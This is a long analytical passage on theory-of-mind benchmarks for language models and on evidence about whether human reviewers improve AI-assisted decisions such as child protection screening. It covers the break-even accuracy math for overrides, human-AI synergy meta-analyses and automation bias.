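The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a test of theory of mind made up of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and heads for the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Does Mary know about the mold? (No, because nobody can see into the can.)
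2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (She will pay.)
3. She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes, given what she knew.)

The first question requires the model to state what Mary knows. The other two require it to apply that knowledge without a hint that it matters. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. These are the results for four of the 21 models, in percent correct:

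| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

A score well below 50 percent means that a model is repeatedly making the same mistake, in this case answering as if the character knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. Its written reasoning focused on how dangerous the snake was and did not address whether the neighbor could know about it.

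The third question is ambiguous because "reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew, or wise given all the facts. A model that uses the second meaning has not misunderstood Mary. But the second question doesn't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still answered it incorrectly more than a third of the time.

This kind of mistake would matter in child protection. Suppose a mother left her son with a babysitter who had a conviction for assault. The conviction was in the agency's file, but nobody had told the mother. A system might correctly state that she didn't know about it and still advise the screener that she had been reckless.

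*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to understand the gap by dividing theory of mind into two steps. The first is to determine whether a situation calls for thinking about someone's mental state, and how deeply, and the second is to reason correctly about it. When a model is asked what Mary knows, only the second step is left for it to do. The gap also appears in games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which two players want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. When asked, GPT-4 could say that the solution was to take turns, but it did not take turns when it played.

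### How much of the gap can be recovered

If a model has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it, a reminder should help. Gu and colleagues tested this by putting the model's own answer about what Mary knew into the prompt for the later questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 96.9 percent on behavior and 84.1 percent on judgment. GPT-4o reached 82.8 percent on behavior but only 42.2 percent on judgment. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped neither model much.

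*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B. Llama correctly stated what characters knew in 99.4 percent of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted their behavior in only 28.9 percent. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2 percent, and adding brief training on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7 percent. Together these measures closed more than half of the gap, with most of the gain coming from the reminder.

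When Saxena and colleagues instead put solved examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on behavior rose to 66.0 percent, but its accuracy on judgment fell from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. They conclude that ordinary testing understates what such models can do, but leave open whether the models also lack some of the necessary reasoning. They did not test larger models, so their figures may not apply to the models a county would buy today.

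A developer could build in the reminder by having the software prompt for what each person knew before it prompts for a prediction. That is easy in Mary's story, which has one hidden fact, but a child protection file may contain hundreds of facts that a parent did or did not know. Even with the reminder, something has to pick out the facts that matter, which is Wagner and colleagues' first step.

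### Broader tests and newer models

Many older tests are now too easy to be informative. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on more than 8,000 questions in Chinese and English. The questions covered 46 types of task, some from existing tests and some new. On the types used in earlier tests, the models' average accuracy on most questions was between 90 and 100 percent. It varied much more on the new types. The best models scored over 80 percent overall.

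Most models did well on emotions, desires and figurative language. They did worst on perception, which includes working out what another person can see from where they stand. The median accuracy there was about 20 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. This weakness could matter when a neighbor says she looked through a kitchen window and saw a father hit his son. Anyone assessing her report needs to know whether she could have seen this from her porch before considering whether she is lying.

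There are fewer results for models from late 2026. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on beliefs about beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. The paper first showed that earlier tests had overstated the depth of their questions. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move the cake, and each knows that the others are watching, then a question with four layers of "thinks" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" In one well-known test, only 2.5 percent of the four-layer questions depended on four separate events.

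You and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which each layer depends on a different event. When the models answered directly, their average accuracy was 73.5 percent for one layer, 44.6 percent for two and 20.0 percent for four. GPT-6 Sol did best, with 92.0, 62.0 and 32.5 percent. In a small trial with three stories, people got a third of the answers right overall and about 9 percent at four and five layers, though they couldn't reread the stories. So failure at four layers doesn't show that models are worse than people.

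The one-layer and two-layer results are more relevant to critical decisions, since a screener may well need to know whether a father believes that the mother knows he called. When a language model only recorded who had witnessed each event, and an ordinary program worked out the answer from those records, average accuracy across all five depths rose to 76.6 percent, from about 55 percent with the best prompting methods. Part of the models' difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of events, which software can help with.

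*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that models answering surveys as particular people understate malicious motives and overstate virtuous ones. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both run in October 2026. If this tendency carried over to real callers, a model would be too ready to believe that an estranged father had only his daughter's welfare in mind. It may not carry over, because answering a survey as someone else is a different task from judging a caller.

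### Conversations and partners

In a conversation, unlike in a written story, the other person reacts to what the model says, and a clumsy reply can end the exchange. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) used 312 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each of which stopped at an awkward moment such as a rejection or a sarcastic remark. Eight models, including Claude 4 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, analyzed the situation and wrote the next message, as did one human expert, a graduate student with a background in psychology. Three annotators scored the results from 0 to 10.

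Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.04 for identifying the other person's motivation, well above the expert's 5.68. But its replies scored 5.94 to the expert's 6.40, and most of the other models were further behind. This gap between analyzing and replying resembles the one in SimpleToM. The models were weakest at analyzing euphemism, irony and vagueness, which leave the important part unsaid. The comparison with the expert is imperfect because the models wrote longer analyses, which probably raised their scores, and the human scores came from only one graduate student. The annotators also gave top marks to replies that took control of the conversation. That may suit a dating app, but a caseworker usually needs to let a frightened parent talk.

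*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) tests whether a model can act on what a partner knows. Two copies of a model play a game in which each has a profession and both must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a chemist, and the words are "bread", "beaker", "mixture" and "house". If both know both professions, they should choose "mixture", which suits them equally. If only the baker knows the other's profession, he should choose "beaker", because the chemist has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows, "house" is the sensible choice.

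Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right word almost every time in the first two situations but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to consider what information its partner had. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, succeeded in only about 20 to 30 percent of games when one player had more information than the other. They tended to confuse what they had been told with what their partner had been told. An agent in the county's office could make the same mistake by writing to a mother about "the allegation" before anyone had told her there was one.

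Such failures occur when agents work together on ordinary tasks. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) examined 242 records in which agents built on models such as GPT-4o had failed to coordinate. In one, the supervising agent acted as if the agent handling Spotify needed a password, when it needed an access token. Only 39 records clearly showed an agent overlooking what another agent knew, needed or intended. Many of the others had different causes or were too ambiguous to classify, so better theory of mind would prevent only some of these failures.

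### Average and consistent performance

Most of these scores are averages, which can hide how dependable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy, consisting of four versions each of 136 problems. It scored each model on single answers and on how often it would get all four versions of a problem right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

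The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4 to 73.7 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, fell from 97.8 to 92.4 percent. If its errors had been spread at random, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70, or 70 percent.

It did better than that because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Asking a model the same question several times will expose an answer that keeps changing, but not one that is wrong every time. Across the models, these two kinds of error each accounted for about half of the shortfall.

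The exam is weak evidence about social intelligence. About 73 percent of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, and only 12 of the 544 questions were about implied meaning. The exam also doesn't show that people are more dependable, because individual people got 90.8 percent of the original problems right and each person answered only once. Its method is still relevant, since none of the emotional intelligence scores shows whether a model would read the same caller the same way from one day to the next. Gemini's contradictory ratings in the situational judgment test suggest that some models would not.

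In 8 percent of its wrong answers on the exam, the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise when a detail of the question called for a different response. It could make a similar error in social judgment, such as disbelieving a truthful father in a custody dispute, if it has read many more stories about fathers who lied.

### Tests built for people

Psychologists designed most of these tests for people, and a test can measure different things in a person and a machine. A spelling test can indicate how much a child has read, but a spell-checker's perfect score is not evidence of reading. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) says that using human ability tests to benchmark AI is fundamentally misleading.

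The most famous test of theory of mind shows how this can happen. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the test taker must say where the character will look. Children generally learn to answer correctly between about four and nine. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on 192 versions of such stories. In half of them, the character stayed and watched the move, so the character's belief about the object's location was true. The final sentence also varied, beginning either "X thinks the book is in the" or "X goes to get the book from the".

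Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the word "thinks" made models more accurate when a character's belief was false and less accurate when it was true. Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. A likely reason is that people often write "she thinks" when she is mistaken, so the word itself makes a model more likely to choose the place where the object isn't. Testing only false beliefs would make this habit look like an understanding of what the character believes. The researchers don't conclude that the models have no theory of mind, and similar verbs affect people's answers too, but the difference between true and false beliefs was far larger in the models.

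People who score higher on false-belief tests also tend to be better at skills such as detecting lies and avoiding tactless remarks. Situational judgment tests help predict how applicants will behave at work, so an employer can learn something from 12 questions. Researchers can't assume that test scores are linked to behavior in the same way for language models. Justin Mittelstädt, who led the study of pilot applicants, told Dolan that a good score does not guarantee socially competent behavior in real situations.

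The failures should be interpreted with the same caution. An adult who expected Mary to report mold she could not see would probably have serious trouble in daily life. GPT-5 made that kind of mistake in a third of the stories, yet it estimated social norms better than nearly everyone in Strimling and colleagues' sample. Few people, if any, would produce both results, so it's misleading to describe a language model as having the social intelligence of an adult, or of a child of a certain age. A county would learn more by having a model interpret recorded calls and comparing its interpretations with any facts investigators later established.

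### The average opinion and one person

Strimling and colleagues' comparison was not quite even, because GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating while each participant gave their own. For example, people rated drinking water at a job interview at 5.39 on average. A participant who saw nothing wrong with it and answered 8 was counted as 2.61 points off, even if she knew that others would disapprove. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still meaningful because people mostly report what they take to be the shared norm, but they acknowledge that a fairer study would ask participants to estimate the average too. The difference in tasks affects the claim that the model beat every participant, but not the R² of 0.89, which involves no comparison with individuals.

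The norms study tested only generalizations, and even a perfect estimate of the average is not the same as understanding one person. Suppose that 70 of every 100 fathers who call three times in a month during a custody dispute mainly want material for a hearing. A model that predicts this for all of them will be right 70 percent of the time without having understood any of them. To do better, it would have to use details that set this father apart, such as his describing a bruise that only someone who had bathed the girl would have seen. People also start from generalizations, and a screener who has heard many such calls may stop listening for details like the bruise.

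The averages were also American, so a model that predicts them well may misjudge a family whose relatives and neighbors have other ideas about, say, how old a child must be to stay home alone. Asking a second model would be a weaker check than if the models erred independently. The four models' errors on the norms test were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.60, so when one misjudged a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction.

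### Scoring systems

Nobody could give these tests to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. None of its inputs represents what anyone believes, wants or feels, and there is no way to ask it whether a mother knew about the babysitter's conviction.

A scoring system can be accurate without social intelligence, because people's intentions affect what appears in their records. A parent who has decided to stop drinking may complete a treatment program, and a formula can use that fact without representing the decision. Scoring systems do lack social intelligence, and more accurate forecasts would not change that. Language models lack it only in part, and how much depends on the model and on whether the task is to describe a person's state of mind or to act on it.

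A county could also combine the two by having a language model, instead of the screener, rate each caller's credibility for the formula. The combined system would have some of the model's social intelligence, along with its mistakes. If the model treated a frightened grandmother's hesitation as a sign of lying, the screener would see a slightly lower score with no indication of the cause.

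## Whether adding a person makes decisions more accurate

A screener who reviews a system's recommendations will correct some of its errors and change some of its right answers to wrong ones. She makes the decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, which depends on how often the system is right to begin with.

### The break-even point

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. Then

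final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term is the right answers she leaves alone, and the second is the errors she fixes. Her review improves on the AI alone only if she fixes more than she spoils, which means that

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 reports, a screener who corrects half of its 100 errors adds 50 right answers. But if she also changes 10 percent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, she loses 90, and accuracy falls from 90 percent to 86 percent. If she changes only 5 percent, she loses 45, and accuracy rises to 90.5 percent. An agency that knows only that its reviewers catch half of the AI's errors therefore can't tell whether they improve accuracy.

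The better the AI, the harder it is to improve on:

| AI's accuracy alone | *c*/*f* must exceed | If she corrects half the errors in 1,000 cases, she must spoil fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 150 of 700 right answers |
| 0.90 | 9 | 50 of 900 right answers |
| 0.99 | 99 | 5 of 990 right answers |

When there are only two options, such as investigating a report or closing it, the condition means that more than half of her overrides must be right. If she overrode cases at random, 10 percent of her overrides would be right with the 0.90 system and 1 percent with the 0.99 system.

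The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of whether people make an AI's decisions more accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7 percent of the time and people who follow it 66.7 percent of the time. Their joint accuracy could range from 33.3 percent, if the people override only right answers, to 100 percent, if they override only errors.

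The formula also counts all errors equally. The screener who fixes 50 errors and introduces 90 does more good than harm if the errors she fixes are, on average, more than 1.8 times as serious as those she introduces. A county might accept the extra errors if she mostly helps children whose reports the system would have closed. But it could also reach more of those children by lowering the system's cutoff, so it should compare her results with those of the adjusted system.

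### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the main evidence on whether people meet this condition. It is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the evidence is largely about humans in the loop.

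The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

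On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Results varied widely. The pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks.

Much depended on who was better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Where the person was better, the pair outperformed both (+0.46). Two tasks from one study illustrate the difference, because the researchers used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for both:

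| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By the formula, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any right answers. The people reading hotel reviews spoiled more answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the meta-analysis did not test this directly.

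### Advice and independent judgment

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, offer a model that shows why a person's own skill matters so much. In their model, the person first forms a judgment, which is right with probability *h*, and keeps it if the AI agrees. When the AI disagrees, she either takes its advice or rejects it. If her errors are independent of the AI's, then

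*c* = *h* × (share of wrong advice she rejects)

*f* = (1 − *h*) × (share of right advice she rejects)

So she can correct the AI only where her own judgment was already right. Greater skill both raises *c* and lowers *f*.

Berger and colleagues estimated how people respond when an AI disagrees with them, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People adopted the AI's advice in only 34 percent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they rejected its advice 80 percent of the time. A screener who behaves this way and is right 80 percent of the time on her own would correct 64 percent of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.64) and overturn about 13 percent of its right answers (*f* ≈ 0.13). With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, she would be right about 84.5 percent of the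 time, which is better than she does alone but worse than the AI does alone. To match the AI's accuracy, she would have to accept 64 percent of its right advice when she is wrong, while still rejecting 80 percent of its wrong advice when she is right.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person judge each case without seeing the AI's advice, and that a second person decide when the first person and the AI disagree. They simulated this arrangement using judgments people had already made without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person would have had to decide 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

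In the invented example, two screeners who are each right 80 percent of the time would reach 92.8 percent accuracy with the same AI, which is synergy. That figure assumes that all three make errors independently. In the actual data they did not, and the second person sided with the AI in 53 percent of the disagreements where it was wrong. The gain from an independent reviewer therefore depends on whether she and the AI tend to make errors on different cases.

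### Experiments with language models

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover generative AI, which includes language models, and draw on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers as of October 26, 2026. As in the 2024 meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself.

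AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second AI system audited another 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it will always lag behind the newest models. If those models are more accurate than earlier ones, a reviewer has to be more selective about overruling them to improve accuracy.

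The most directly relevant trials are in medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which the median diagnostic score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Physicians did benefit from AI in later trials. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested workflows in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both workflows improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that physicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

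*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to apply the formula. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first unaided and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The study's counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians avoided 31 of the model's 92 errors, so *c* was about 0.34. They gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases the model got right, so *f* was about 0.10. The ratio of *c* to *f* was therefore about 3.2, but it had to exceed 7 for the physicians to improve on the model.

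That model was Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest available. On a larger set of questions from the same source, GPT-5 with the same search tool answered 93 percent correctly, which would raise the required ratio to about 13. But these were exam-style questions with all the relevant facts written down. A dermatologist in a clinic can also look at the rest of the patient's skin and ask when the rash began.

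Conversing with an AI may produce better results than getting a single piece of advice from it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o 71 percent and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39 percent. Chatting raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama. Both pairings did better than the person or the AI alone, and people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

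The break-even formula assumes that the AI's answer is fixed before the person sees it, but in a conversation the person can question a step or supply a missing idea and get a better answer. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment with one-way advice, the pairs did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A screener who receives only a score is getting one-way advice, but one who consults a language model could question its answers if she has time to discuss each report.

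The study also found that people whose messages showed more attention to what information the AI had and needed did better with it, but there was no clear sign that they did better alone. Theory of mind, one part of social intelligence, may therefore help a reviewer understand the AI as well as the family. The evidence is correlational, however. Other language models rated the messages for signs of theory of mind, and a clear, detailed message might get a high rating and a good answer even if its writer hadn't considered what information the AI had.

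### Whether the experiments gave people a fair chance

A second team led by Julian Berger argues that the 2024 meta-analysis underestimates what people can contribute (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*). The team re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable or when they themselves were.

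The re-analysis, revised in August 2026, estimates synergy with and without feedback. The intervals are 95 percent credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the statistical model is right:

| Experiments | Synergy (*g*) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explains its answer, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
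| AI explains its answer, with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made an estimated difference of 0.34 overall (interval −0.01 to 0.69), and a larger one, 0.60, when the AI explained its answers (interval 0 to 0.94). This fits the idea that explanations help people only if they can check whether a convincing explanation tends to come with a right answer. But the +0.30 comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call the results correlational and ask for experiments that test feedback directly.

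Even if feedback helps, screeners and bail judges often don't get it, so laboratory sessions without feedback resemble their jobs more closely than sessions with it. A radiologist whose hospital sends her the biopsy results is better placed to learn, so the argument from learning is stronger for some critical decisions than for others.

In three experiments with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had useful signals about its reliability. This reduces how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones. But someone who has learned only to follow the AI can at best match its accuracy, so having them approve its decisions does not improve them.

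Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the options, how the researchers will score each outcome, and how the evidence relates to the truth. In one hypothetical study they describe, participants use an AI's predictions to decide whether to book a flight. Participants know the AI is right 80 percent of the time but not how often flights are delayed, so even a perfect reasoner could not tell how much weight to give a predicted delay.

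Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions with AI, only ten met this standard in at least one condition. The criticism undermines claims that participants were biased or relied on the AI irrationally. It weakens the accuracy comparison less, because Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed experiment can show how access to an AI affects performance. If the AI alone scored 73 percent and the pair scored 69 percent, the pair did worse in that setting, whatever the reason. It remains uncertain whether the same people would do worse in a job where they understood the goal and the odds.

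### Knowledge the machine lacks

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI had the same information. For example, someone judging a hotel review read the same text the model had classified. She could contribute only a better interpretation, so she usually had little to add where the model already interpreted such texts better than she did. By contrast, screeners, doctors and judges often know something that isn't in the file the AI is given.

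The break-even condition shows how strong that extra knowledge has to be. The ratio *c*/*f* compares how often a person has grounds to override the AI when it is wrong and when it is right. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, overriding improves accuracy only if those grounds are more than nine times as common when it is wrong. Suppose the screener distrusts a low score when the caller hesitates, and callers hesitate in 30 percent of the reports the system gets wrong and 15 percent of those it gets right. The ratio is only 2, so overriding on that basis makes decisions less accurate, although hesitation could still be a useful input to the model. But if she learns that the child moved to an aunt's house last week, and the system's recommendation assumes he is still at home, the ratio may be far above nine. Such facts are rare, so she would correct few errors, but she would almost never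 overturn a correct recommendation.

Laboratory experiments are poorly suited to measuring this kind of contribution. Hullman and colleagues point out that when participants use their own knowledge, scoring them against a fixed dataset also tests whether that knowledge matches the data. A nurse who knows that a symptom means something different in her town could lose points for a judgment that is correct for her own patients. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each participant's prediction before showing them the AI's, to measure what the participant knew independently.

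The closest thing to a direct test in the 2024 meta-analysis involved physical therapists who reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave it feedback about particular features before it made the assessment. The AI was right 93 percent of the time with their feedback and 87 percent without it, while the therapists alone were right 75 percent of the time. This is synergy, but it reverses the roles of human-in-the-loop control, because the therapists supplied information and the AI made the final judgment. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and their average synergy was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 analysis also found more synergy where people and AI did different parts of a task, but it can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effects of other features of those experiments.

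Vaccaro told MIT Sloan, in *When humans and AI work best together*, that people excel at subtasks involving contextual understanding and emotional intelligence. That would support the third premise of the argument for human-in-the-loop control, that the person supplies the missing social intelligence. But the meta-analysis did not sort tasks by how much emotional intelligence they required, and language models now outscore people on many written tests of it. Social intelligence may help more with getting information from people than with interpreting it. For example, a screener who gets a frightened grandmother to say what she saw learns something that no model could have found in the county's records.

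Once the screener types that fact into the file, a language model can use it too. A supervisor who then approves the recommendation after reading the same file has no extra information to add, however well she understands people. Accuracy is therefore a better reason to have a person talk to the family than to have one sign off afterwards. The exception is a reviewer who knows something that never reached the system, as Allegheny's screeners do when they have spoken to the caller and the model has only the records. An agency could find out how often this happens by requiring reviewers to note, with each override, which fact the system lacked.

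## Whether people keep catching the machine's errors

A reviewer who has knowledge the system lacks still has to notice when its recommendation is wrong, even after months in which it has nearly always been right. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then rely on a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. That person has to handle the most unusual situations with little recent practice at routine work.

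### Why checking is harder than doing

Errors are harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a particular kind of object, much as airport screeners search bags. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A child protection screener who reviews 20 recommendations a day from a system that is right 99 percent of the time will see about one error a week, so she will come to expect the next recommendation to be right.

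Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. A reviewer can click "approve" without paying attention, whereas someone who does the task herself has to attend to it to get it done.

Earlier reviews summarized in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) report that people rely on automation more when they are under time pressure, have heavy workloads, or find its output hard to verify. Accuracy also increases reliance, because people check a system less once they believe it is reliable.

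A fluent answer may have a similar effect. In an Anthropic analysis of how people use Claude, reported by The Decoder, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning when a conversation produced something finished, such as a document or a small app. These differences are small, and people who ask for finished documents may already differ from other users.

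Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A screener makes an error of omission when she closes a report that the system scored low, even though the caller described an injury. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55 percent of the time, even though they had the information to catch the problem.

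### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

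| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The radiologists also departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying. No AI was involved, so the study measures how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how they work with a particular product.

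In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six cases from short written descriptions in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

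Three other physicians scored both groups' reasoning without knowing which group was which. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent.

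The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group also had sound advice on three cases. If those physicians did as well on these three cases as the first group did, they averaged about 62 percent on the cases with wrong recommendations, a drop of 23 points. But the trial had no group that worked without AI. Sound advice could have helped physicians who would have missed a diagnosis on their own, so part of the drop may come from losing that help, and only the rest from automation bias. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, since everyone took it.

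### Noticing that a system has failed

Reviewers sometimes have to notice that the whole system has stopped working, as well as catch individual errors. In an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 percent to 60, then 50, and finally zero. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Only six physicians (12.5 percent) volunteered that the system had become worse, and 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

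In the last stage the AI was always wrong, and a physician could be right only by rejecting its answer, so the physicians' 58 percent accuracy means they rejected it more than half the time. But most of them did not conclude that the system had broken down. This matters in a hospital because a doctor who rejects one answer after another without noticing the pattern will not tell anyone to switch the system off. The physicians were also less accurate than the AI while it was working well, scoring 81 percent to its 90.

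In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would learn from results that contradicted an AI. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and immediately after each decision they saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent recovered without it.

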